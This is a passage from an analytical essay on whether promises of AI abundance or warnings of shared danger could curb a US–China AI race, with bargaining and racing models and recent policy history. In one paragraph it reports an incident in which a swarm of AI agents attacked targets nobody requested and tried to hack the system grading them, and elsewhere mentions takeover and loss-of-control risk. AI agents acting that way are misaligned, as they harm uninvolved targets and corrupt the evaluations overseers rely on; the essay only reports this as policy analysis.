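Two governments that both want to share must still agree on how. Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, argued that scholars had focused on whether states would cheat on agreements and paid too little attention to how states settle the terms. When states care a lot about later payoffs (a long "shadow of the future"), they have less reason to cheat because the other side can retaliate. But the terms also matter more to them, so each side has more reason to wait for the other to give way.

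In his model, two states choose between two deals. Both would prefer either deal to none, but they disagree about which is better. On a scale from 0 to 1, the first state gets *x* a year from its favourite deal and *y* from the other, and the second state gets the remainder. Going without a deal costs them *c*₁ and *c*₂ a year, and both discount the future at a rate *r*. If they don't settle at once, the average delay is

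(*x* − *y*) / *r*[1 + *c*₁ + *c*₂ − (*x* − *y*)].

As the discount rate *r* approaches zero, the delay grows without limit. In Fearon's example, a state's gain over having no deal is 20% larger under the better deal than under the worse one. At a discount rate of 10% a year, the states reach agreement within a year about 63% of the time. At 2%, the same formula gives 18%.

In the model, the delay grows when the gap between the two deals widens relative to the cost of having neither, or when states are more patient. Making every gain and cost a thousand times larger would leave the delay unchanged, so the model does not imply that bigger stakes alone make states bargain harder.

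To apply the model to the earlier example of A and B, suppose there are only two possible deals, one giving A nine-tenths and the other giving B nine-tenths. Treat the logarithmic gains as yearly values, and set the value of no deal at zero.

| Total after growth | Average delay at a 10% discount rate | Average delay at a 2% discount rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 16 years | 79 years |
| 1,000 | 2 years | 10 years |

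Greater abundance shortens the wait for a deal, because A and B lose more with each year they go without one, while the difference between the deals stays the same. Even if A and B valued resources in proportion to their quantity, the delay at a 10% discount rate would fall from 80 years to 40. The objection to Drexler is therefore weaker on this point than it first appears.

The main difficulty is that Drexler's argument works best with patient leaders, who look far enough ahead to treat the whole expansion as a single decision, and in the table those leaders wait five times as long to settle.

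These are the longest average delays the model allows, and they assume that nobody can propose a compromise, such as an even split. In models where the parties can propose any division and know each other's position, they typically agree immediately. Long delays can return when each side is unsure how long the other can wait, because holding out then shows strength.

Fearon interprets the early Cold War this way. President Eisenhower and his secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, knew the arms race was costly, but they thought the Soviet Union would reach its limits first. In a June 1955 memo, Dulles wrote that the Soviet economy could not keep up indefinitely and that America's greater military potential gave it a bargaining power that "should not be cheaply relinquished". An American official who believes AI will widen the country's lead could make the same argument for delaying a deal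 with China.

Fearon also expects states to bargain seriously only when they think they could enforce an agreement. Washington and Beijing have agreed to talk about AI incidents but have not begun negotiating limits on the race, so holding out is probably not yet the obstacle, though it could become one if verification improved.

### From "Situational Awareness" to a Manhattan Project

On 4 June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former member of OpenAI's Superalignment team, published *Situational Awareness*, a book-length essay. He argued that artificial general intelligence (AGI) was plausible by 2027, and that superintelligence would follow soon afterwards and give its owner a decisive military advantage. One chapter was titled "The Free World Must Prevail", and another predicted that the US government would eventually run its own AGI project.

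Fortune (2025) observed that Aschenbrenner's essay did not disappear after a brief debate in specialist forums, as most long essays about AI risk do. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who had overlapped with Aschenbrenner at OpenAI, told the magazine he had sensed that someone in national security would read it and conclude, "This requires action." By 2 August, *AI Timelines and National Security* (Kannegieter, 2024) had appeared on the national-security site Lawfare, questioning the assumptions behind the essay's 2027 date. In September, Ivanka Trump, the former president's daughter, shared the essay on social media.

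On 19 November 2024 the US–China Economic and Security Review Commission, a bipartisan body that advises Congress, published its annual report. According to the news site MeriTalk, the first of its 32 recommendations was that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI. The 793-page report mentioned AGI only in the passages recommending the race and offered no evidence that China was racing to build it. One commissioner, Jacob Helberg, told reporters that China was racing, and that countries that are first to exploit rapid technological change can often shift the global balance of power.

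People have often treated the essay as the cause of the recommendation, which came five and a half months later. The timing fits, since the essay had reached the right circles by then, and both documents call for a national effort to get to AGI first. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), a later paper on such an effort, links to the Commission's report, a post by Ivanka Trump and the essay consecutively in its footnotes. That shows how later writers grouped them, but not that any commissioner relied on the essay.

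Other explanations for the recommendation are also plausible. The Commission exists to examine rivalry with China, so it would have been looking for something to say about AI anyway. The Manhattan Project is an obvious comparison for any large technological race. AI models were also improving quickly that year, which could have impressed the commissioners without Aschenbrenner's essay. A citation in a draft or an account from a commissioner's staff would be much better evidence of the essay's influence than the timing. Until such evidence appears, it is fair to say that the essay helped make AGI a subject for national-security readers, but its effect on the recommendation is unproven.

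The recommended programme has not come about either. *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* (Dubach, 2026) compares the essay with events up to 21 May 2026. Most of the technology and infrastructure predictions Dubach examined had come true, gained support or were on course, but most of the political prescriptions were unfulfilled or policy had moved the opposite way. The laboratories had not merged, Congress had not spent trillions, and the government had loosened export controls. Dubach calls the political verdict provisional because some of the essay's deadlines run to the end of the decade.

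The case therefore supports the worry that a persuasive account of how powerful AI will become can spread quickly among people who think about rivals and give them a new reason to want to win. It does not show that a government will then do as the author asks.

*Against Aschenbrenner* explains the danger through securitisation theory, which holds that people turn a subject into a security issue by talking about it as one. On this view, Aschenbrenner erred by treating AI mainly as a question of national security, which made international collaboration look less feasible than it was. An advocate of abundance would at least start from a subject other than national security.

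### Promising abundance and seeking the lead

In October 2024, Dario Amodei published *Machines of Loving Grace*, one of the best-known descriptions of what AI could do for humanity. An advocate of Paretotopia could have written much of it. Amodei suggested that AI could compress 50 to 100 years of biological progress into five to ten, and he described economic growth of 20% a year as a dream scenario for developing countries.

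For international politics, however, Amodei proposed that a coalition of democracies seek a clear advantage in powerful AI, even if only a temporary one. The coalition would secure its supply chain, scale up quickly and keep adversaries from getting chips. It would then use military superiority as a threat and offer a share of AI's benefits to countries that supported it. He hoped that eventually even its worst adversaries would be better off accepting this offer than continuing to compete.

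Amodei understood the promised gains, which he had set out himself, and used them to argue for getting ahead. His plan also depends on abundance, because a rival is more likely to accept the coalition's terms if they are generous. As the earlier arithmetic showed, with enough growth B gains even from a one-tenth share. Great gains therefore allow a leader to win a rival's agreement with a smaller share, which makes a bid for leadership look more practical and more humane.

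The plan also resembles Dulles's reasoning in 1955, in that the leading side accepts the burden of competing because it expects better terms later. Aschenbrenner similarly suggested in his essay that the United States offer China a deal, including the peaceful benefits of superintelligence, once it was clear that the United States would win.

Amodei chose this order of events because he feared what autocracies would do with powerful AI and wanted democracies to be able to set the terms. Someone who shares that fear will not see an even split as the natural alternative to dominance. But the Chinese government would be one of the adversaries that had to give in, and would probably see an offer to share after defeat as a demand for surrender. Amodei has since argued for slower development.

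Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, combined the same ideas in August 2026. In his essay *The future is for everyone*, quoted by Rendall and colleagues, he stressed the importance of actions that "accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals".

### Eight years of race rhetoric

In 2018, the year of Drexler's London talk, Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge University warned of three dangers in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*. Talk of a race could create fear and discourage dialogue even if nobody was racing. An actual race could lead developers to neglect safety and make conflict more likely. A victory could concentrate power in too few hands. They suggested describing AI as a shared priority for the global good rather than as a race, which is close to what Drexler was proposing.

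Their suggestion has not prevailed. Rendall and colleagues conclude that a narrative of a race already under way has taken hold in the United States, and cite Ó hÉigeartaigh's more recent work, including the chapter *The most dangerous fiction*. They also judge that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence, so the American narrative may describe a race that has not yet begun.

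Edemilson Paraná's commentary in Beijing Review describes how talk of an AI race could become self-fulfilling. If each side assumes that any restraint will let the other pull ahead, speeding up seems rational to both. American restrictions encourage China to become self-reliant, and Chinese advances then persuade Washington that it needs stronger restrictions. Paraná also notes that OpenAI has called AI a race the United States "can and must win" when arguing about infrastructure and policy, so the language has commercial uses too.

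Beijing Review is a Chinese state publication, and China would benefit if Washington relaxed its restrictions. The argument is still plausible, and Paraná accepts that the rivalry is real. It is harder to establish how much harm talk of a race does by itself. Officials might talk this way because they are already in a race, and the survey experiments described earlier found mixed effects from such messages.

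In 2018 Drexler could hope to introduce abundance as a new subject. By 2026 many listeners were already asking what the winner of an AI race would get, and they could take an account of enormous gains as the answer.

### If the promise is oversold

Bostrom's definition of an information hazard covers only true information. The promise of abundance may not qualify, because it may be false. In *The Mirage of Abundance* (*Journal of Social Philosophy*), Jens Jørund Tyssedal argues that AI cannot end scarcity and considers what this implies for AI risk.

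Scarcity could outlast a great expansion of output in at least two ways. First, it could move to something else. Fortune's *AI doesn't end scarcity, it relocates it* (2026) gives the examples of energy, which AI requires, and customers' attention, which becomes more valuable when every company can generate the same offer. Second, people could keep competing however much they had. One reader of the forum post *Post-scarcity is bullshit* objected in the comments that it conflated two claims, one about the nature of competition and the other about the human desire for status.

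Drexler doesn't claim that scarcity will end, so the objection doesn't refute him directly. His argument depends on a large increase in the things leaders care about. But the incentive to share is weaker if some of those things, such as territory or rank, stay fixed in quantity. Suppose that fixed goods make up half of what A values, and that the rest grows a thousandfold. A grab for nine-tenths of everything then breaks even at a 15% chance of failure, up from 8%. If fixed goods make up nine-tenths of what A values, the break-even chance rises to 46%. A government that cares mainly about its position relative to others would be roughly in this last case.

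Overselling the economic gains from AI also does more damage to the case for cooperation than to the case for racing. AI could turn out to be a great military asset while adding only a few percentage points to economic growth. A government that had agreed to share because it expected thousandfold gains would then lose its reason to keep the agreement, but the military reason for racing would remain.

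### Pairing the gains with the futility of dominance

Drexler's reply is that the message pairs abundance with a second point, that no one can be sure of winning a race for it. In *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, he makes this point right after describing the gains. A leader who accepted both points would see racing as a reckless way to risk a huge shared gain.

The half of the message about futility matters more than the half about gains, because without it the message could become an argument for racing. Leaving out the gains would weaken the message. One leader might expect thousandfold growth but think a grab for nine-tenths has a 95% chance of success. In the original example he needs only 92%, so he goes ahead. A second leader might expect growth of only 50% but give a grab a 30% chance of success. He needs 41%, so he shares, even though he has never heard the case for abundance.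 If the race only decides who gets the larger share, the choice depends on the odds of winning and growth has no effect on it.

Drexler himself warns in *When Ideas Round to False* that ideas lose their qualifications as they spread. The simpler version may still be roughly right, or it may be false but spread faster than the original and replace it. People may then act on the false version, or they may rightly reject it and dismiss the original along with it. In the worst case, experts debunk the false version so often that nobody will consider the true one.

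Drexler's main example is his own proposal for atomically precise manufacturing. He proposed guiding chemical reactions, but the popular press turned this into building "atom by atom", and then into tiny robots with fingers that pick up atoms and stack them. Chemists correctly said that such robots were impossible, and the original proposal lost its reputation too. Drexler is not a neutral judge of this dispute, but the two versions do differ.

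The argument about abundance has even more qualifications that can be dropped. It applies to a single large decision, under a particular view of how quickly gains lose their value, between powers that can defend themselves and cannot be confident of winning. Without those conditions, it becomes "AI will make everyone rich", which an official can dismiss as utopian, or "AI is the greatest prize in history", which she can use in a budget request. Drexler mostly encountered dismissal with nanotechnology, but the second version, which people accept, is more dangerous for an AI race.

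Aschenbrenner's essay included an offer to share the benefits with China, though only after an American lead was secure. The Commission recommended racing but included no such offer. Nobody has shown that the commissioners drew on the essay, so we can't conclude that they dropped the offer from it. The comparison still shows which part of the idea a body concerned with rivalry found worth recommending.

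The futility of seeking dominance can be stated briefly. In 1985 Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev declared that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought", and diplomats still repeat the sentence. Serious arguments support a similar statement about AI. Rendall and colleagues report Fearon's more recent view that countermeasures could protect nuclear deterrents even against superintelligence, and others' view that espionage could make any lead short-lived. Bostrom also argued that a country already far ahead in military technology may end up worse off by hurrying, because its discoveries leak and both sides reach more destructive weapons sooner.

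But leaders in 1985 could picture what a nuclear war would do to their own cities, whereas the outcome of an AI race is uncertain. "Nobody can be sure of winning" is a much weaker claim than "nobody can win", and a competitive government may respond to it by spending more. To have the effect Drexler wants, the message has to include an explanation of why extra effort would not make winning certain, and people tend to leave out that kind of qualification when they repeat a message.

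The pairing will probably survive among specialists who read the full argument and can question one another about it. It is much less likely to survive the repeated retelling that Drexler hopes for when he asks readers to pass his ideas on. Working through his ideas in full, as *how and why to read drexler on ai* recommends, would preserve the conditions but keep the audience small. Anyone addressing a wider audience would do better to start with the futility of seeking dominance and then discuss the gains, so that listeners who remember only the first half still have a reason not to race.

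## Whether shared danger moves governments more than shared gain

The case for cooperation based on shared danger requires people to believe less than Drexler's case does. According to this argument, a race to build the most powerful AI endangers everyone, including the winner, so even a selfish government should prefer restraint, whether or not it expects abundance. Most recent calls to slow AI development are based on danger. But like Drexler's, this argument works only if leaders understand what is at stake, and even then a government can decide to race.

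### Three arguments from danger

Katzke and Futerman argue that the assumptions used to justify a race to superintelligence also make it ruinous. Those assumptions are that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that states are rational and know this. A nuclear-armed rival that expected to lose its deterrent would have reason to attack a superintelligence project's data centres before the project succeeded. Only an extremely rapid jump in capability could give such an advantage, and developers would be most likely to lose control during such a jump. Whoever did keep control would also hold overwhelming power at home, which could end the democracy that the race was meant to protect.

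In their illustrative payoffs, mutual restraint is worth 10 to each side and a mutual race is worth 1. If one side races while the other holds back, the racer gets 2 and the other gets 0. A state then needs to be only about 11% confident that its rival will hold back to prefer restraint, compared with 87% in the earlier example based on Drexler's matrix. The numbers are invented, but they illustrate how danger can make winning itself unattractive, which larger gains could not do.

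Katzke and Futerman also give an example in which danger does not restrain a government. Suppose Washington thinks it has a 10% chance of losing control of a superintelligence it builds. It also thinks there is a 20% chance that China will build one if Washington holds back, which it considers just as bad. Washington will then go ahead, knowing that it is risking human extinction. A warning about AI changes its choice only if it makes building seem more dangerous than holding back.

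In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) revise the payoffs of a race step by step. They care more about how the payoffs rank than how large they are.

| | Neither races | Racing alone | Both race | Holding back alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As advocates of racing see it | 3 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| With the dangers of a race and doubts about winning | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| With the benefits of cooperation | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 |

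Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum count takeover by AI, misuse of it by whoever controls it, and preventive war among the dangers. Their doubts about winning come partly from how easily a rival could steal or sabotage a leading model. Yet in the second row, racing never does worse than holding back. Restraint becomes the better reply to a restrained rival only when the value of mutual restraint rises from 3 to 5. They justify that rise by the risks that cooperation would reduce, but shared economic gains could have the same effect if only cooperating states received them. If the gains also raised the value of racing alone to 5, restraint would lose its advantage.

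Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, ask how bad a disaster must look before a moratorium on superintelligence serves a state's own interest. In their model, a state that races and wins has a 15% chance of losing control of what it built. In return, racing improves its odds. Two evenly matched states each win half the time if both pause, but a state that races against a pausing rival wins about 82% of the time. If the loser gets nothing, their formulas give the following results, with the cost of disaster expressed as a multiple of the value of winning safely:

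- Below 1.6, each state races whatever the other does.
- Between 1.6 and 8.9, each state pauses if it expects the other to pause, and races if it expects a race.
- Above 8.9, each state pauses whatever the other does.

These figures assume little uncertainty about whether anyone can build superintelligence. If that uncertainty doubles, the 8.9 falls to 2.2.

A lead also affects when each state will pause. If one state has an 88% chance of winning when both make the same choice, it will pause whatever its rival does once the harm from disaster exceeds about 1.4. The state behind will keep racing against a paused leader until the harm exceeds about 3.6. The same warning may therefore persuade the leader but not the follower, which matters when American companies ask China to slow down.

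### What leaders would have to understand

All three papers' arguments depend on states changing what they believe. Katzke and Futerman conclude that the challenge is to establish "mutual understanding of the dangers". Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum consider cooperation far from unrealistic if the leading nations come to understand the risks of a race. Roussel and colleagues write that states act on the danger they perceive, whatever the actual danger. An advocate who appeals to shared danger has to go through the same steps as Drexler, from making the idea discussable to making it common knowledge.

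Roussel and colleagues think governments already see more danger than they used to. They cite the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause, which more than 30,000 people signed, President Biden's executive order on AI safety that October, and the declaration that 28 countries signed at Bletchley Park in November. Britain and the United States then founded AI safety institutes. These events show that warnings can reach governments quickly. But none of the measures limited how fast anyone could build AI, and President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025.

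Spreading the warning can also make matters worse. Katzke and Futerman note that a state could race without much risk of war if its adversaries did not realise how important superintelligence was. Explaining the danger to those adversaries would give them a reason to strike. Briefings on danger and briefings on abundance share a fault, since both involve telling officials that AI will bring enormous power.

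### How much danger makes restraint pay

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, worked out how high the risk must be before two selfish competitors will slow down together. In their model, two firms each choose a speed of development, from 0 (pausing) to 1 (racing), and can change it at any time. Safety, which could mean the state of alignment research or the readiness of institutions, advances at a fixed speed *g* between 0 and 1. A disaster can happen only while the more capable firm's AI is ahead of safety, and it would permanently end both firms' profits. Pausing does not remove the risk at once, because the AI stays dangerous until safety catches up.

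A firm's profit grows at a rate α as its own capability advances and shrinks at a rate β as its rival's does. If both race, profits therefore grow at α − β a year. If both pace themselves to stay level with safety, profits grow at only *g*(α − β). Let *r* be the discount rate and λ the yearly hazard of disaster, and suppose that the hazard is constant once capability is ahead. For each dollar of current yearly profit, the two paths are worth

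pacing: 1 / [*r* − *g*(α − β)]

racing: 1 / [*r* + λ − (α − β)].

Pacing is worth at least as much as racing when

λ ≥ (1 − *g*)(α − β).

The right-hand side is the growth the firms give up by pacing. Pacing is worthwhile if the yearly risk it avoids is at least as large as the yearly growth given up. The table illustrates this condition for the case where safety advances at half the maximum speed of AI.

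| Profit growth if both race | Yearly hazard needed | Chance of disaster in ten years at that hazard |
|---|---|---|
| 4% | 2% | 18% |
| 20% | 10% | 63% |
| 69% (doubling every year) | 35% | 97% |

If the benefits of advancing arrive faster, the firms will tolerate more danger before they slow down. At the growth rates behind Drexler's thousandfold expansion, they would keep racing even if disaster were almost certain. Faster safety research makes them slow down at a lower level of danger. With *g* at 0.9 and growth of 20%, a hazard of only 2% is enough.

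Firms may keep racing even when the danger is high enough to make pacing worthwhile. When the danger is between (1 − *g*)(α − β) and (1 − *g*)α, both racing and pacing are stable, so the outcome depends on what each firm expects the other to do. If α is 12%, β is 8% and *g* is 0.5, this range runs from 2% to 6%. Above 6%, racing is no longer stable, because the leader gains by slowing down briefly even if its rival never does.

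The discount rate has no effect on these limits when the hazard is constant. If the hazard rises as capability gets further ahead of safety, a lower discount rate favours pacing, because patient firms give more weight to the dangerous later years. Faster growth also gives those years more weight, which partly offsets the effect of growth shown in the table. For example, suppose the discount rate is 25% and the hazard is proportional to the gap between capability and safety. If this hazard discourages racing as much as a constant hazard of 2% when growth is 4%, it would be equivalent to a constant hazard of about 4% when growth is 20%, still well short of the 10% needed.

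This result counts against a simple message of abundance, but less than it might seem to. It concerns how quickly gains arrive, not how large they are. Multiplying every profit by a thousand would leave the limits unchanged, because racing and pacing would both be worth a thousand times more. Fudenberg and Koh also leave out gains that come only from cooperating, the kind Drexler offers. Their players are firms that lose only their profits in a disaster. Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier to sustain if firms also cared about the harm to society. They think the results might apply to the United States and China but do not model states.

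The firms also value each extra dollar equally, whereas Drexler assumes that each extra dollar matters less as wealth grows. Suppose instead that both sides value resources logarithmically, discount the future at 25% a year, and would keep only a hundredth of their present resources after a disaster. Both would be better off pacing once the hazard reached about 0.4% with 4% growth, or about 1.7% with 20% growth. Faster growth still makes restraint harder, but people with a lot to lose would give up some growth at a far lower level of danger.

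### The reasons companies and governments have given

In 2026, people who called for restraint or negotiated over AI mostly gave danger as their reason. The table lists that reason separately from the role of gain and national advantage.

| | Danger | Gain | National advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employees' statement, July | The main reason | The eventual aim | An obstacle, since no country wants to slow alone |
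| Amodei's essay, September | The main reason | The opening theme and eventual aim | A condition, since the United States must keep its lead |
| *AI 2040: Plan A* | The main reason | Not the reason for acting | A motive for racing that a joint regime must contain |
| US–China dialogue, September | Half of the agenda | Half of the agenda | Left aside |
| Shenzhen talks, November | The reason for the understanding on military AI | No part in that understanding | The reason for keeping the American lead |

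The employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* warned that AI development could accelerate "beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems". They also mentioned gain, writing that the world may need to buy time "to realize AI's potential". *More than 1,200 AI workers are asking for Washington's help* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the signatories included senior executives at competing companies. By September the list had grown to 1,386 names. This is good evidence that a warning can unite commercial rivals, although they asked the government for tools to slow down later and did not promise to slow down themselves.

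Amodei began his September essay with the gains, including cures for most major diseases within five to ten years and "a world of abundance and empowerment". He then gave two reasons for slowing down, both of them dangers. The first was that AI had begun to speed up its own development that summer. The second was an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, in which a swarm of AI agents attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the system that was grading them. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the internet.

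Such incidents give the argument from danger an advantage over the argument from gain, because every government can learn of an attack on the same day and know that the others have learned of it too. No single event has yet shown governments a thousandfold gain.

Under Amodei's plan, AI companies would first give outside evaluators access like employees have. Companies in democracies would then agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and democratic governments would finally try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to the first step immediately. Fudenberg and Koh's model supports this step. A company that can hide its internal AI models can race in secret and build a lasting lead before its rivals respond, so pacing is harder to sustain the longer the secrecy lasts. Embedded evaluators could shorten the period of secrecy.

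The model fits less well with Amodei's promise that companies could slow down "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI". In Fudenberg and Koh's pacing equilibrium, a follower keeps racing until it has caught up, and a leader that chooses to accommodate it waits. Amodei instead wanted the United States to pull further ahead of China. According to Global Times' *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026), he wrote that his proposed restrictions on China could "widen America's lead significantly over the next 3-5 years", but accepted that pacing AI worldwide would require China's cooperation.

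Other American company leaders backed the essay. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk did so the same day, as Murphy (2026) reported in *Sam Altman, Elon Musk Back Anthropic CEO's Call to Slow AI Development*, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind soon followed. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed that commercial racing was dangerous but pointed out that Amodei's company was winning, and questioned whether the industry should regulate itself.

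The reaction in China was harsher. The state-run Global Times quoted the technology commentator Xiang Ligang calling Amodei's language about China "hostile" and "groundless". An expert told the paper that such claims risked turning AI safety into a zero-sum contest. A state newspaper has its own reasons to say this, but a freelance policy adviser made a similar point in a letter to The Straits Times, *Anthropic CEO’s China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation* (2026). The adviser argued that China was unlikely to negotiate after Amodei had described it as a grave danger, and cited a study in which hostile descriptions of an adversary made the public less willing to cooperate against a common threat. The adviser acknowledged that the study did not cover political leaders.

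A Chinese AI researcher's blog post shows why neither danger nor gain may be enough to stop a race. *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (Zhang, 2026) describes how Liu Shengyu, who works at the AI company DeepSeek, imagined one future in which AI greatly raises everyone's standard of living and another in which a few companies control most resources and the best AI. Liu disliked the race and expected AI to match his own skills within a year, but he thought other companies would continue if he stopped. He also did not trust Anthropic or OpenAI to supply advanced AI openly and cheaply to everyone. He believed in both the danger and the possible abundance, and kept racing because he distrusted the people who might control AI. Liu is only one employee, but a Chinese official could easily reason the same way.

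The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040: Plan A*, the scenario behind the joint US–China regime described earlier, relies on danger in two ways. In the scenario, the US government acts because it is losing control of events. Fudenberg and Koh also list it among the works in which the threat of sabotaging or destroying a rival's data centres could sustain cooperation. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum examine a similar plan by other writers and find that it would work only if the main powers already believed in it. They also warn that it could lead to nuclear escalation, and that better algorithms might eventually let states build dangerous AI without large data centres. They are undecided about whether states should try it.

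The two governments have done less than any of these plans propose. Concern about shared danger motivated both of the concrete results described earlier, the channel for serious incidents and the understanding on military decisions. But Bessent also cited danger to defend the American lead. He saw the rival's AI as part of the danger, and therefore as a reason to stay ahead.

On this record, shared danger has done more than shared gain to start conversations between governments, but neither has limited the race. The comparison is not quite fair, because advocates have campaigned on danger since at least 2023, with thousands of signatures and real incidents to cite, while nobody has run a comparable campaign on shared abundance.

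### A reason to stop and a reason to settle

A government that is warned only about danger learns why it should stop, but not what it will get if it does. If it fears both the technology and its rival, it may try to win first and slow down afterwards. To give up that plan, it has to believe its country could live well without winning.

The model by Roussel and colleagues can be used to estimate how much that belief would help. They let the loser of the race receive some of the benefits, and find that when the gap between winner and loser is smaller, states will pause at a lower level of danger. The table applies their formulas to the earlier example, in which the winner gets nine-tenths of the total, the loser gets one-tenth, and both value resources logarithmically. The two states are evenly matched, and the harm from a disaster is again measured as a multiple of the value of winning safely.

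| What the loser gets | Loser's gain as a share of the winner's | Cost of disaster needed to pause if the rival pauses | Cost needed to pause if the rival races |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0% | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| One-tenth after tenfold growth | 24% | 1.0 | 6.5 |
| One-tenth after thousandfold growth | 71% | None | 1.9 |

With thousandfold growth, two states that trusted each other to pause would pause even if a disaster meant losing only the gains they had hoped for. A state facing a rival that kept racing would still need to fear something worse. Part of the fall in the last column comes from the unit of measurement, since winning is also worth more when the total is larger. On the logarithmic scale, the loss needed falls from about 19 with tenfold growth to about 14 with thousandfold growth, which is a useful reduction, but a government would still have to fear the disaster a great deal.

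Gain helps in Roussel and colleagues' model and hurts in Fudenberg and Koh's because the two models treat waiting differently. Roussel and colleagues assume that states which pause can still build superintelligence, only more safely, so a pause protects the gains without reducing them. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, every year of restraint means less growth. A real pause would, to some extent, both protect the gains and reduce growth. Amodei hoped to gain a year or two. If racing carries a 15% chance of losing everything, a two-year delay is worthwhile at a discount rate of 5% if it brings that chance below about 6%. At a discount rate of 2%, it only has to bring it below about 11.5%. Neither threshold depends on the size of the gains, because larger gains increase the losses from delay and from disaster in the same proportion.

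The useful part of the abundance message is therefore that a country would still do very well without winning. Explaining how much the other side would receive gives leaders a reason to settle, but if advocates dwell on how soon the gains could arrive, leaders have a reason to hurry instead. Advocates also need the danger message to create urgency, because without it a confident leader would still prefer nine-tenths of the gains to half.

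An offer to share also counters a suspicion that warnings tend to provoke. When the leading company or country says that everyone should slow down, those behind can reasonably suspect that it wants to stay ahead. An offer of access to advanced AI, or of a fixed share in what it produces, would be easier to believe because the leader would be giving something up. It would also address Liu's worry about who controls the technology. The leader would have to make the offer before its advantage was secure, since a rival that had already lost could not enforce it. The US–China dialogue has benefits on its agenda, so the two governments can discuss such terms there, but the understanding that Bessent described in Shenzhen did not include any.

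## Why security institutions and domestic politics may override changed beliefs

Even if the leaders of both powers expect abundance, and each knows that the other does, neither decides policy alone. Defence ministries and intelligence agencies prepare for what a rival could do, whatever its leader says, and an agreement needs the support of a legislature, a party or an electorate. In *Coercive Cooperation*, Drexler lists three obstacles to cooperation: gaps in knowledge, the inertia of institutions organised around winning, and the fear that a rival will exploit any concession. Briefings on abundance could close the gaps in knowledge, but they would probably do much less to reduce inertia or fear.

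### Planning for the worst case

In the RAND commentary *America Should Assume the Worst About AI*, Chorev and Predd (2025) recall how events overturned three American presidents' plans. The attacks of September 11 ended George W. Bush's plan to reduce US commitments abroad. Revolutions in the Arab world drew Barack Obama back into the Middle East, and Russia's invasion of Ukraine ended Joe Biden's hope of stable relations with Moscow. Chorev and Predd argue that officials could have foreseen many of the forces behind these events but mostly failed to plan for the hardest forms they might take. They want Washington to prepare now for similar shocks from AI, which might come within the current presidential term.

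Their title is harsher than their argument. They ask officials to prepare for bad events, not to assume that China means harm, and they call for "humility and caution" in judging rival strategies. They also expect some ideas that seem infeasible today to look urgent later, which is close to what Drexler says about his own contingency plans. But all three of their examples are unwelcome surprises, and the steps they recommend are meant partly to "turbocharge U.S. competitiveness". An agency that prepared this way would have a plan for a Chinese breakthrough but would be much less likely to have one for a Chinese offer to share.

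Security planners have good reasons to plan for the worst case. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 convention banning biological weapons and then secretly ran an enormous biological weapons programme. Wrongly expecting good faith may lose a war, which is worse than the money wasted by wrongly expecting hostility. This habit is a difficulty for Drexler, because a planner who ranks options only by their worst outcomes gives no weight to gains. She would make the same choice whether cooperation would bring 50% growth or a thousandfold expansion, because neither figure appears in the worst case.

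Worst-case planning would also count against racing if officials applied it consistently, because a race could end with developers losing control of their AI or with a nuclear-armed rival attacking to prevent its own defeat. But an agency whose job is to watch a rival will probably assume the worst about the rival and something closer to the average about its own country's programme. Rendall and colleagues quote a warning that officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control of AI to avoid falling behind, much as some people in the Cold War said they would rather be dead than Red. Drexler would do better to persuade such officials to include the dangers of racing among their worst cases than to tell them more about the gains.

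### Budgets, missions and secrets

Some organisations owe part of their budgets to the rivalry. The Pentagon's AI budget request rose from roughly $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024, according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* (2026), while officials and contractors were warning about China's ambitions. One of those contractors, Scale AI, won a $249 million defence contract in 2022. Its chief executive at the time, Alexandr Wang, told a House subcommittee that China was spending three times as much on AI as the United States.

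Budgets can matter even when everyone acts in good faith. An office tasked with keeping ahead of China will tend to recruit people who think the task is important. If the threat receded, they would have to justify keeping the office.

Such an office might also accept that AI will bring great gains and still draw what Drexler would consider the wrong conclusion. Mazarr and Agachi (2025), in *Building a U.S. National Strategy for the Artificial Intelligence Era*, expect AI to increase "productivity, growth, efficiency, and, ultimately, national power". They call it a new "sorting mechanism in geopolitics", which suggests that some countries will rise and others fall. An official responsible for national power will care less about how much the world's output grows than about whether her own country gets more of it than China. If she cares only about the ratio between the two countries' portions,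 growth of any size gives her no reason to share, as the earlier arithmetic showed.

Secrecy makes these views harder to change. People who work on a classified programme can't test their assumptions on outsiders, because outsiders can't see the evidence behind them. If an academic at a track-two meeting argues that nobody can be sure of winning, an official can reply that she would think differently if she had read the intelligence. The academic can't rebut this, and the official may be right.

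This barrier is still fairly low for AI. Rendall and colleagues observe that the competition does not yet have the secrecy and technology controls of the nuclear arms race. Companies hold much of the relevant knowledge, and their employees publish research and change jobs. A government project to build superintelligence would change that, so outside experts probably have a better chance of being heard now than after such a project begins.

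### Intentions that may change

A government that trusts its rival's present leader still has to consider what the rival will want later. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, ask how the United States could convince adversaries that it would never use powerful AI to threaten their survival, an act they call trampling. They identify two difficulties:

- **The power shift problem.** A country's behaviour while rivals can still hit back is weak evidence of how it would behave once they can't.
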